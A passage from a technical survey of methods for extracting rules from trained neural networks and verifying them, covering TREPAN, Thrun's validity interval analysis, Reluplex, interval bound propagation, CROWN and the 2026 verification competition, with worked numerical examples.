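This rewriting does explain the network. Aytekin points out that the ranges are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. The last line also shows that the network will fail badly on larger numbers, such as x = 5, where it gives about 14.5 instead of 25. But because the network has only one input, a graph of its output would have shown the same problems.

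The tree is less clear for larger networks. With more inputs, each question in the tree concerns a weighted sum. The example unit would become the question "is 4B + 4C + 4D − 4E greater than 6?", and the tree does not turn that sum into logic. The number of endings can also double with each hidden unit. A first layer of 64 units can produce a tree with up to 2⁶⁴ branches, which Aytekin calls intractable before pruning. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, had presented this growth as an advantage of networks, showing that M units of a suitable network can represent a tree with 2^M endings.

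The conversion works even less well for sigmoid networks, because a smooth curve has no straight segments. Aytekin treats the curve as having infinitely many, which makes the tree infinitely wide, and concedes that this may not be useful. The sigmoid networks that Benítez and colleagues studied therefore have no finite exact tree of this kind.

### A 2025 test of exact rewriting

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the conversion much more efficient by building only the branches that cases in the data follow. Doubling the size of the network multiplies the memory needed by three or four, compared with about 400 for an earlier exact algorithm. Converting a network with 10,000 hidden units still takes between 31 and 630 gigabytes.

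The program creates only the branches that the data used to build the tree reach, so the tree is guaranteed to match the network only on that data. A new case may require a missing branch, which the program can add only if it still has the original network. Removing only impossible branches would keep the tree exact for every input, but would take much more time and memory.

Monke and colleagues hoped the trees would be directly interpretable, but found them "too complex to understand" because each question combines many inputs. They instead used the linear function at the end of each branch to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. These contributions exactly describe the network's calculation for a given case, but they are not rules, and the researchers did not test whether they help people.

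Monke and colleagues compared the results with those of widely used methods for estimating the importance of inputs. On five of eight data sets, two of these methods ranked the inputs in much the same order as the tree did for the network as a whole. On the other three, the rankings agreed little or tended to be reversed. The numerical values differed widely on all eight. Monke and colleagues regard their own figures as the ground truth, but they acknowledge that "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning, so a difference does not always show that the other method is wrong.

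The trees were most informative when they were small. Some networks with nonlinear units behaved as a single linear function across the whole data set, which suggested that they were more complicated than the task required.

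## Learning rules from the network's answers instead of its weights

A trained network can classify any input, including inputs that weren't in its training data. Craven and Shavlik (1994) used this ability to extract rules in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. Their method treats extraction as a learning problem, in which a program learns from examples that the network has labelled. Most earlier methods searched for rules and tested them one by one.

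An ordinary learning program has a fixed set of examples, but here the program can choose as many inputs as it needs and get the network's class for each one. Each such request is a membership query. Because the program uses only the network's answers, the network does not need on-off units, clustered weights or special training. However, its inputs must be a list of features, and its outputs must be classes or numbers that someone can convert into classes.

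The 1994 method still wrote separate rules, and it had to check whether every input in some region belongs to a given class. Craven notes that this check is easy for a single layer of weights but difficult for a network with hidden units. Finding cases that no rule covered also became harder as the rules accumulated. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), a successor that avoids both problems. It uses only membership queries and produces a decision tree, which gives an answer for every possible input.

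### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven's thesis describes the refined version of the program. It takes these steps:

1. Run every training case through the network and replace the correct answer with the network's answer.
2. Estimate from the training data how often each input takes each value. For a continuous input, place a bell curve on every observed value and average the curves.
3. At each node of the tree, count the training cases that arrive there. If there are too few, draw new cases from the estimated distributions, subject to the conditions on the path to that node, and have the network label them.
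4. Find the single yes-or-no condition that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by building an M-of-N test around it.
5. Make a node a leaf, or ending, if the network gives the same answer for every case there and the sample is large enough.
6. Otherwise put the node in a queue, and next expand the one that promises the largest gain in fidelity.

The new cases in the third step matter most at nodes deep in the tree. One of Craven's data sets had 303 heart patients, and after five even splits each node would have only about nine of them, too few to choose a good test. In most of his experiments, TREPAN used at least 10,000 cases per node.

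For the fifth step, the sample must contain at least

z²(1 − ε) / ε

cases, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. To be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than 5% of cases, the program needs 52 unanimous answers.

The order of expansion depends on

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those for which the node's current answer matches the network's. A node that receives 60% of cases and matches on 95% of them has a priority of 0.03. One that receives 10% and matches on 75% has a priority of 0.025, so it waits, although its answers are less reliable.

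### The first two splits of a small tree

Suppose the example unit has an extra input, G, with a weight of 12. G alone is enough to turn the unit on, because even when E is true the sum is at least 12 − 4 = 8, which exceeds the threshold of 6. When G is false, the unit behaves as before. Suppose also that G is true in 60% of the training cases, each of the other inputs is true in half of them, and the inputs are independent.

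TREPAN does not use the network's weights. It starts with a single leaf. The network outputs yes in the 60% of cases where G is true and in 5/16 of the other 40%, which is 72.5% of all cases. A tree that always outputs yes therefore has a fidelity of 72.5%.

To compare possible tests, the program calculates how much each one reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If the network answers yes for a share p of the cases, the uncertainty is

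H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Before any test it is H(0.725) = 0.85. Splitting on G leaves no uncertainty in 60% of cases and H(5/16) = 0.90 in the rest, an average of 0.36. The reduction, or information gain, is 0.49. Any other single input gives a gain of only 0.02. Adding a condition to G makes the test worse, since even the best addition, such as "G or B", has a gain of 0.30. G alone becomes the first split.

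When G is true, the network always answers "yes", so that branch ends in a leaf. When G is false, the network usually answers "no", and labelling that branch "no" raises the tree's fidelity to 87.5%. The remaining errors are all in this branch, which has a priority of 0.4 × 5/16 = 0.125.

For the second split, the program considers only cases in which G is false. With 500 training cases, about 200 would arrive here, and the program would draw another 9,800. It then builds up a test one condition at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one:

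| Test | Information gain |
|---|---|
| B | 0.12 |
| At least 2 of {B, C} | 0.21 |
| At least 2 of {B, C, D} | 0.42 |
| At least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} | 0.90 |

The last test removes all the uncertainty, and the tree now matches the network on all 32 input combinations. The example suits TREPAN because a single M-of-N test happens to describe what remains after the first split. On real data, a statistical check rejects any added condition that does not significantly change how the test divides the cases.

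### Choosing between fidelity and size

Craven objected to unit-by-unit methods mainly because their rule sets tend to grow with the network, even when a larger network has learned nothing more complicated. TREPAN's trees have to describe only the function that the network computes. In one experiment, TREPAN extracted trees from ensembles of 20 networks that diagnosed telephone faults by combining their predictions. The ensembles averaged nearly 11,000 weights and thresholds, but the trees averaged 9.5 tests.

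The user can also control how detailed the tree is by setting a maximum size. TREPAN adds one test at a time, so a single run produces a series of trees, each slightly larger than the last. The program returns the tree within the size limit that best matches the network on held-out cases. None of the earlier methods that Craven reviewed offered this control.

He tried it on a network that Crites and Barto had trained, without rule extraction in mind, to control elevators in a simulated building. The resulting tree has four tests and agrees with the network on about 90% of decisions. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally.

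However, larger trees are not always more faithful to the network. On promoters, fidelity hardly improved as the trees grew. Craven attributed this to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which a small tree cannot express. A tree's size therefore depends on both how complicated the function is and how well trees suit it. Trees grown a whole level at a time were about as faithful as those grown by expanding the most promising node first, as TREPAN does. The main benefit of TREPAN's order was finer control over size.

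### What ignoring the weights gives up

A tree learned from a network's answers cannot show how the network produces them. TREPAN could not distinguish two networks that give the same answers but have different hidden units. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to find and repair the part of the network responsible for a mistake, though it does not matter to someone who only wants to predict what the network will do.

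*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large pretrained networks for tabular data, sets a stricter standard. A rule must match the model's answers, and must still match them after an intervention that preserves only the components specified in the rule. A rule can meet the first requirement and fail the second if the model also depends on other components. The second requirement can't be applied to a TREPAN tree, because the tree doesn't specify any components.

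Craven replied that TREPAN could also describe part of a network. If a program records whether a hidden unit's activation is high or low, TREPAN can learn a tree that predicts this from the inputs. It could also learn a tree for a group of units, for example one that predicts when all of them are highly active. This may help if a concept is spread over several units. Both uses require access to the activations but still no assumptions about the weights.

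The reply answers only part of the objection. The tree would show when a unit is active, but not how earlier units activate it or how later layers use the result. Someone also has to decide which units to examine and what counts as high activation. Craven conceded that for knowledge-based networks, where many units keep a known meaning, rules for individual units might work better, perhaps combined with a global method.

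### What the sample leaves out

The tree's fidelity also depends on which inputs the program tries. Craven tested this by switching off parts of TREPAN. On the heart, promoter and NETtalk data, trees learned without the extra cases TREPAN generates were clearly less faithful. On the telephone data, however, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when the program used only the training cases. The telephone inputs depended on one another in known ways, but TREPAN drew each input separately, which produced misleading combinations. Drawing all values with equal probability made the telephone trees far worse still.

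TREPAN tries to capture some of these dependencies by re-estimating the distributions at deeper nodes, but this made almost no difference in Craven's tests. The way it draws cases that satisfy an M-of-N test also adds a distortion. For "at least 1 of {B, C}", it picks one of the two conditions, makes it true and draws the other at random. If each is normally true half the time, both are true in half of the drawn cases, but in only a third of all cases that satisfy the test.

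A tree can keep matching its network when conditions change. The elevator tree, learned from downward traffic, matched the network on 89.4% of decisions for that traffic and on 90.8% and 91.9% when upward traffic was added. But this result comes from one network, and the method doesn't guarantee it.

Rare behavior is harder to capture. If the network does something unusual in one of every 10,000 cases drawn at a node, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 will contain no example. Even if an example appears, the node will have low priority because the tree and the network disagree on so few cases, and the tree may reach its size limit before the node is split. More sampling reduces the risk but cannot eliminate it for a realistic network. A promoter network, for example, has 4⁵⁷ (about 2 × 10³⁴) possible inputs. TREPAN therefore cannot meet the demand for validation under all possible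 input conditions.

### Recent tests of models learned from answers

A test from November 2026 suggests that well-chosen queries can find some rare behavior. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, examine all 32 models using only queries and write, for each model, a formula that reproduced it.

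GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. One flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious and changed the predictions for only 1% of the training patients, yet GPT-6 Astra found it in all three attempts on that model. It constructed its own inputs, so it could test unconscious patients as easily as common ones, while TREPAN would have drawn few of them. The test was also favorable because the flaws were large and the prompt named the kinds of problem to report. The only flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals.

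Its formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, but they had a median of 128 terms. A 42-term formula fitted by an analyst accounted for 95.9%. Liu and Yang also supplied the weights for two of the neural networks, which raised the figure for those networks only from 94.7% to 95.1%. This supports Craven and Shavlik's view that a network's answers are enough to describe what it computes, though two small networks are limited evidence. The reports of problems were less reliable than the formulas. Of the reports that a program could check, 15% described something that the program could not find in the model.

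A close match is also weak evidence that the rules are true of the world. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear formula closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.92, but did worse at predicting the actual costs. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered stroke models, and only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Anyone who extracts rules to make scientific discoveries has to test them on new data as well as on the network.

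## Proving rules about the whole network with validity intervals

A program that learns rules from a sample of a network's answers can miss behavior outside the sample. Thrun wanted rules that a program could prove, so that each would hold for every input it covers. These rules mention only inputs and outputs, so the hidden units can take intermediate values and need no individual meaning, as in the distributed representations Thrun had in mind.

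A typical rule has the form "if each input lies within a given interval, then the class is C". This form works for true-or-false inputs and for continuous ones, such as an angle that must lie between 20 and 40 degrees.

### Passing intervals forward

The starting point is the calculation behind Gallant's 1993 interval test. Each input to a unit has a lowest and a highest possible activation. The unit's lowest net input combines the least favorable values:

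lowest net input = (positive weights × lowest activations) + (negative weights × highest activations) − threshold

Swapping the lowest and highest activations gives the highest net input. Since the sigmoid always rises with its net input, applying it to the lowest and highest net inputs gives the range of the unit's activation.

Suppose that, in the example unit, B and C are true, E is false and D is unknown. The lowest net input is 4 + 4 + 0 − 6 = 2 and the highest is 4 + 4 + 4 − 6 = 6, so the activation lies between 0.88 and 0.998. This proves the rule "if B and C and not E, then A". If E is also unknown, the net input can fall to −2 and the activation to 0.12. The test then rejects the rule "if B and C, then A", which is wrong when D is false and E is true.

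For a single unit with independent inputs, these ranges are exact. With a hidden layer they can be too wide, as a small network with one input X, between 0 and 1, shows:

| Unit | Incoming weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 8 from X | 4 |
| H2 | −8 from X | −4 |
| Output | 8 from H1, 8 from H2 | 6 |

As X rises from 0 to 1, H1 rises from 0.018 to 0.982 and H2 falls from 0.982 to 0.018. The two activations always add up to 1, so the output's net input is always 8 − 6 = 2 and the output is always on. But forward propagation treats the hidden units as independent, so it allows both to be 0.018 at once. The output's net input could then be as low as −5.7, so the test can't confirm a rule that is true for every X.

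### Working backwards from the opposite answer

Thrun's validity interval analysis also passes information backwards. A validity interval is a range within which a unit's activation is assumed or proved to lie. To test a rule, the program assumes that the rule is wrong and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give the inputs the intervals stated in the rule. Give every other unit the interval from 0 to 1.
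2. Give the output an interval that contradicts the rule. If the rule concludes that the output is on, this interval runs from 0 to one half.
3. Take two neighbouring layers. Convert each activation interval in the upper layer into a range of net inputs by reversing the sigmoid: net input = ln(a / (1 − a)).
4. Write these ranges as inequalities. Each net input is a weighted sum of activations in the lower layer, so all the inequalities are linear.
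5. In the forward phase, find the lowest and highest net input that each upper unit can have under these inequalities, and tighten its interval accordingly.
6. In the backward phase, find the lowest and highest activation that each lower unit can have, and tighten its interval too.
7. Repeat for every pair of layers until a contradiction appears or the intervals stop shrinking.

Steps 5 and 6 use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear inequalities. The intervals never grow, so the process converges. A contradiction proves the rule, because it means that no input can both satisfy the rule's conditions and produce the opposite answer. If no contradiction appears, the rule may be true or false.

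For the example unit, suppose B and C are true, E is false and A is off. The net input must then be zero or less, so 4 + 4 + 4D − 6 ≤ 0, which requires D to be −0.5 or less. Since D lies between 0 and 1, this is impossible.

The backward phase also proves the rule about the small network. If its output is off, 8H1 + 8H2 is at most 6, so H1 and H2 add up to at most 0.75. The intervals then tighten as follows:

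- Each hidden unit is at least 0.018, so the other is at most 0.732.
- H1 can be this low only if X is at most 0.626, and H2 only if X is at least 0.374.
- Within that range of X, both hidden units are at least 0.268, so neither can exceed 0.482.
- H1 now requires X to be at most 0.491, while H2 requires it to be at least 0.509. No value of X meets both conditions.

But tightening separate intervals does not always succeed. Suppose the small network has two identical copies of each hidden unit and output weights of 4 instead of 8, so that it computes the same function as before. If the output is off, the four hidden activations add up to at most 1.5. Any one of them could be 0.982 with the other three at 0.018, since the total would be only 1.036, so no interval shrinks and the proof fails. Two identical units always have the same activation, but separate intervals can't represent this.

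Thrun acknowledged that handling each layer of weights separately could make the program miss correct rules. One remedy is to divide the problem. If the program tests X from 0 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to 1, it finds a contradiction in each half, and the two contradictions together prove the rule for the whole range.

Linear programming also allows more general conditions than an interval for each input. The M-of-N rule for the example unit, "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}", can be written as

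B + C + D + (1 − E) ≥ 3

This means B + C + D − E is at least 2, so the weighted sum is at least 8 and exceeds the threshold of 6. This one proof covers all four rules that subset search finds for this unit. The same kind of test could check M-of-N rules from another extraction method.

### Finding rules to prove

The analysis tests rules but doesn't generate them. Thrun described two ways to search for rules to test. The first starts from a single case, such as a training example, and treats it as a rule that covers only that case. The program then widens the rule's intervals a little at a time and keeps each change if it can prove the wider rule.

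The second approach starts with the most general claims, such as "every input belongs to class C" and "no input belongs to class C". When the program can't prove a claim, it divides the input region into smaller parts and tests a claim about each. Thrun also suggested training a decision tree on the network's training data and testing the tree's rules. The program still has to prove each of these rules, so their source doesn't affect their reliability.

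### The robot arm

Thrun tested the first search method on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The network took the joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's tip and its angle to the table. The arm could hit the table it stood on, so a set of angles counted as safe only if the tip was at or above table height. The network had five hidden units and learned from 8,192 examples. The paper lists four input units, which is probably a mistake, since the rules use all five joint angles.

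The program picked random joint positions. Whenever no existing rule covered one, it grew a new rule from that point:

| Rules extracted | Average share of the input space per rule | Share covered by all the rules together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

According to the paper's text, 11 rules cover more than half the space, but its table shows 100 rules covering less than half.

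Some individual rules were short and general. From one starting position, the program removed eight of the ten possible bounds on the joint angles and proved this rule:

- If the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then the position is safe.

This rule alone covers 17.1% of the input space. Starting points near the boundary between safe and unsafe produced much narrower rules. Because the boundary is curved and each rule covers a region with flat sides, no finite number of rules can cover the whole space.

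The rules also overlapped heavily. Without overlap, the first 10 would have covered almost 98% of the space instead of 30.2%. With 10,000 rules, an average position in the covered region fell under about 40 of them. The program did not prevent this overlap because it checked only whether a new rule's starting point was already covered.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) lists correctness and coverage among the properties of an ideal set of rules. Thrun's method guarantees correctness but sacrifices coverage, whereas a TREPAN tree covers every input but may disagree with the network on some. Thrun's guarantee is also only that the rules are true of the network, so if the network predicts the wrong height for the arm's tip, a proved rule can still classify a collision as safe.

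The method was also slow because each test required many runs of linear programming. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules could ever be found for every network, but expected the method to scale better to deep networks than approximate extraction, whose errors can build up from layer to layer.

### Reluplex

Research on proving statements about networks later grew into its own field, neural network verification. Researchers in this field usually try to determine whether every input in a given region produces an output that meets a given condition, a statement of the same form as one of Thrun's rules. In verification, however, a person normally supplies the condition, such as a safety requirement, and the program only has to prove or refute it.

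Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed *Reluplex*, an algorithm for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Like Thrun's program, it assumes the opposite of the property to be proved, uses linear programming and tightens the bounds on each unit. The main difference is that Reluplex handles all the layers together and can divide the problem into cases.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its net input and one for its output. It starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may violate other requirements. It then repairs these violations one at a time, including any ReLU whose output doesn't match its net input. If the same ReLU needs five repairs, the program considers two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive, because the ReLU is linear in each. In principle, the search always ends with either a proof or a counterexample,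 an input that violates the condition.

The number of cases can double with every ReLU. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all such problems. In practice, the program often split only about 10% of the ReLUs before tighter bounds settled the rest.

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, while earlier verification tools had handled networks with at most 20 hidden units. One of the conditions tested was close to an extracted rule: if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex proved it in about five hours, after 58,914 splits. Another proof took 50 hours. For a different condition, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed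 with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

These proofs had a small weakness because Reluplex, for speed, used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but did not claim a complete guarantee.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, went back to the simplest part of the method, the forward calculation. They described each interval by its centre and its radius, or half-width:

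new centre = weights × old centre − threshold

new radius = absolute weights × old radius

In the example unit with D unknown, D has a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, while B, C and E have a radius of zero. The new centre is 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and the new radius is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This gives the range from 2 to 6 again. For a whole network, the calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it needs no linear programming.

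However, the ranges are often too wide, as in the small network with H1 and H2. Gowal and colleagues therefore used the ranges during training. For each training image, the program calculates the worst outputs that the ranges allow when every pixel can change by a small amount. It then adjusts the weights so that even these outputs give the right class. This training keeps the ranges narrow enough for a proof.

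The largest of their three main networks had 230,000 hidden units. The verified error rate is the share of test images for which the program can't prove that the network gives the right class under every permitted change to the image. This training lowered that rate from 3.67% to 2.23% on images of handwritten digits with small permitted changes, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

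This approach has the same limitation as training a network for readability. It provides guarantees for a specially trained network, but the ranges may be useless for an ordinary one.

### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method that loses less information between layers. CROWN encloses each unit's activation function between two straight lines. It then works backwards through the network, using these lines to write upper and lower limits on the output as weighted sums of the inputs. The highest and lowest values of these sums are easy to calculate.

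CROWN shares Thrun's strategy of replacing a curved function with linear limits, and it also handles sigmoids. However, separate intervals lose the connection between hidden units that depend on the same input, while CROWN's lines can preserve it. In the small network, both hidden units have net inputs between −4 and 4. In that range, the sigmoid never falls below the line

0.40 + 0.145 × net input

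The net inputs of H1 and H2 are 8X − 4 and −(8X − 4). When CROWN adds its lower limits for H1 and H2, the terms with X cancel, which leaves H1 + H2 ≥ 0.80. The output's net input is therefore at least 8 × 0.80 − 6 = 0.4, so the output is always on. The same calculation proves the rule for the version with four hidden units, where validity intervals failed unless the program divided the range of X.

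The straight lines are still approximations, so CROWN by itself can fail to prove a true statement. But it is fast; Zhang and colleagues reported that it calculated limits for a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on a single processor core. A later system, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the lines to tighten the limits and, like Reluplex, divides difficult problems into cases.

### Whether verification descends from Thrun's work

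These researchers probably developed their methods independently of Thrun. Katz and colleagues don't cite him, and the earliest network verification work they cite dates from 2010. Gowal and colleagues trace their method to interval arithmetic and recent verification papers. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues discuss Thrun in their accounts of related work. Albarghouthi (2021) writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that verification and neural networks had almost no connection until very recently.

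The resemblance arises because interval arithmetic and linear programming are general tools, and both are natural choices for proving statements about a network of weighted sums.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verification tools now compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. A tool could solve a problem either by proving the condition or by finding a counterexample:

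| Tool | Place | Score | Conditions proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Dividing problems into cases appears to matter a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that used CROWN's limits without splitting, proved only 544 conditions, although it also ran on less powerful hardware and took part in fewer benchmarks.

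The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier. Its 18 problems involved changes that varied from a single pixel to a slight change across the whole image. The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, but the time limit is now 116 seconds per problem.

Network size alone is a poor measure of progress, because the size of the input region also matters. Many of the image problems allow only tiny changes to one picture. In one set, each colour value can change by at most 1/255 of its range. But the robot-arm rule with two conditions covered more than a sixth of all possible inputs. One set of control problems in the competition does have conditions that must hold throughout a bounded input space, but those networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

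Difficult cases remain even for networks trained to make proofs easier. In a run to choose problems for one benchmark, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers within 1,000 seconds per question. For the hardest network, it failed to settle 14%.

The tools can also make mistakes. The organizers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

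Some conditions in one benchmark resemble Thrun's rules. The benchmark concerns networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and these conditions require the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the inputs lie within given intervals. Engineers wrote them to specify what the networks should do. Using a verifier to discover what a network actually does would still require a search like Thrun's, with a new proof each time the program widened a rule.

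## Do hidden units act as on-off switches?

Unlike Thrun's validity intervals, subset search and M-of-N extraction assume that every hidden and output unit is close to 0 or close to 1.

Towell and Shavlik called this assumption "not particularly restrictive" because a slope factor s can make the sigmoid steeper:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × net input))

The steepness parameter s is 1 in an ordinary sigmoid, but MOFN sets it to 5 or more when it retrains thresholds. Craven notes that Fu also used steep sigmoids.

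### How rounding produces errors

The inputs of the DNA networks are exactly 0 or 1, so treating units as on or off first causes errors at units that receive signals from other hidden units. Suppose B, C, D and E in the example are hidden units. If B and C are at 0.7 and the other two are at 0, the weighted sum is 5.6, which is below the threshold of 6, so A stays off with an activation of 0.40. But the rule "if B and C and not E, then A" treats B and C as true, so under the rule A is on.

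If D rises to 0.2, the sum becomes 6.4 and A turns on. D still counts as false, so both cases have the same true and false inputs but different outcomes. No rule based only on which inputs are true or false can predict A correctly in both cases.

The opposite error also occurs. With B at 0.9, C and D at 0.45 and E at 0, the sum is 7.2 and A is on. Only B counts as true, so under the rules, A is off.

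The example unit's rules hold if every true input is above 5/6 and every false one is below 1/6. In the worst case, B and C are just above 5/6, D is 0, and E is just below 1/6, so E still subtracts a little from the sum. At these limits, the sum is 4 × (5/6 + 5/6 − 1/6) = 6, which is exactly the threshold.

Errors can also build up over several layers, even if each unit would be correct with inputs of exactly 0 or 1. KBANN translates "if both conditions hold" into a unit with two weights of 4 and a threshold of 6. Suppose each unit in a stack of layers requires two units from the layer below, and all the original inputs are true:

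| Layer | Activation with weights of 4 and a threshold of 6 | Activation with weights of 8 and a threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

Under the rules, every unit is on, but with the smaller weights the signal fades until activation in the third layer falls below one half. Doubling the weights and thresholds, which has the same effect as setting s to 2, keeps the signal strong through any number of layers.

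This supports Towell and Shavlik's view that a steeper sigmoid solves the problem, but steepening a trained network can change its answers. When B and C have activations of 0.7, their net inputs are about 0.85, so raising s to 5 raises both activations to 0.99. The weighted sum becomes 7.9 and A turns on. The rule is correct for the steeper network, but the original network left A off.

If the sigmoid were steep from the start of training, a hidden unit in the wrong state would hardly learn, because backpropagation scales each hidden unit's correction by the slope of its sigmoid. At a net input of 2, that slope is about 0.1 when the steepness s is 1 but only 0.0002 when s is 5.

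### Evidence from trained networks

Alexander and Mozer reported p*, the best-fit scale of their weight templates. It is low when a unit operates in the middle of the sigmoid. If a unit matches its template perfectly, its net input is p when exactly M antecedents are true and −p when M − 1 are true.

In four small logic problems, the average p* for hidden units ranged from 2.72 to 5.68. On a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, these net inputs would give activations of 0.94 and 0.997. The extracted rules were correct for every input pattern. The lowest value came from a network that learned to turn on when A and B are both true or when all four of its inputs are false. Another value, 5.40, came from a network trained with a penalty on intermediate hidden activations, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

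These problems favored the assumption. The networks trained on every possible input, usually until each output was within 0.05 of its target. Towell and Shavlik, by contrast, stopped training once outputs were within 0.20 of their targets, and an output of 0.8 requires a net input of only 1.4. They also applied gentle weight decay, which tends to keep net inputs small.

Alexander and Mozer also used a network with three hidden units to diagnose breast tumours. They extracted the hidden units' rules first, then briefly retrained the output unit to adjust to the simplified hidden units before extracting its rules. The rules classified 95.2% of test cases correctly, against 95.8% for the network. The approximation therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this case, although the retraining may have helped.

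Two other results support Craven's objection that hidden units often use intermediate values. One hidden unit in NeuroRule's main example needed a middle level of 0.24. In the splice-junction network, some of the unnamed units settled near 0 or 1 only when the sigmoid was gradually steepened.

The assumption that hidden units act as on-off switches is most plausible for small logical tasks and for networks that start from rules. An ordinary network may satisfy it, but a user has to check the activations first.

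### Networks that choose the largest output

Craven considered the on-off assumption poor even for output units when a network has several classes. Such a network often predicts the class with the highest output, whether or not that output is above one half. If three outputs are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, the network predicts the first class, but under on-off rules no class applies. If they are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, two classes apply under the rules, but the network predicts only the first.

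Towell and Shavlik avoided this conflict by counting a case as correct only if every output was within 0.5 of its target. If a network compares its outputs, the rules have to compare them too, as Gallant's MACIE did. Thrun's method can also prove that one output is higher than all the others, because that condition is a set of linear inequalities.

### Allowing more than two levels

One way to drop the assumption is to cluster each unit's activations into several discrete levels, as Setiono and Liu did. The rules can then distinguish an activation of 0.24 from 1, but the number of combinations grows. For ten units, going from two levels each to three raises it from 1,024 to 59,049.

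Another option is a logic with more than two truth values. Leandro (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, used units whose activation equals the net input, cut off at 0 and 1. Every connective in Łukasiewicz logic, a system that allows intermediate degrees of truth, corresponds to a unit of this kind. Its versions of "and" and "or" are

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

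x or y = min(1, x + y)

A unit with two weights of 1 computes "and" if its threshold is 1, and "or" if its threshold is 0. If two conditions are each three-quarters true, their "and" is half true and the unit's activation is also one half, so nothing is lost to rounding. However, training usually produces weights such as 0.6 or 1.7, which don't correspond directly to either connective.

### Sound extraction

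Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, kept true-or-false rules but proved that their method is sound, meaning that every rule it produces is true of the network. The method counts a unit as true only if its activation exceeds a chosen minimum.

The proof relies on a partial ordering of the possible inputs. In the example unit, replacing E with "not E" makes every weight positive, so making another condition true can only raise the sum. If B, C and "not E" together turn the unit on, any larger set that includes them does too. If B and C alone leave it off, then either one by itself also leaves it off.

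This ordering saves many tests. If all four sets of three conditions turn the unit on and all six pairs leave it off, a program can infer the results for the other six combinations with certainty.

Garcez and colleagues identify a class of networks they call regular, in which the pattern of weights allows this reasoning to work for the whole network. They proved that extraction from these networks is also complete, so the rules capture everything the network does. Other networks always contain regular subnetworks. The program extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them in a way that preserves soundness.

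The price is completeness, as D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledged in an earlier report with the same main title. The example unit shows why caution can leave gaps. Suppose its inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and the minimum for "true" is 0.9. When exactly three of its four conditions hold, its activation is 0.88, just too low. Only when all four hold does it reach 0.998. A program that must guarantee 0.9 can therefore write just one rule:

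- If B and C and D and not E, then A.

This rule is correct, but it covers only one of the five combinations that turn the unit on. A lower minimum would include the other four, but rules for the next layer would then have to hold for weaker inputs.

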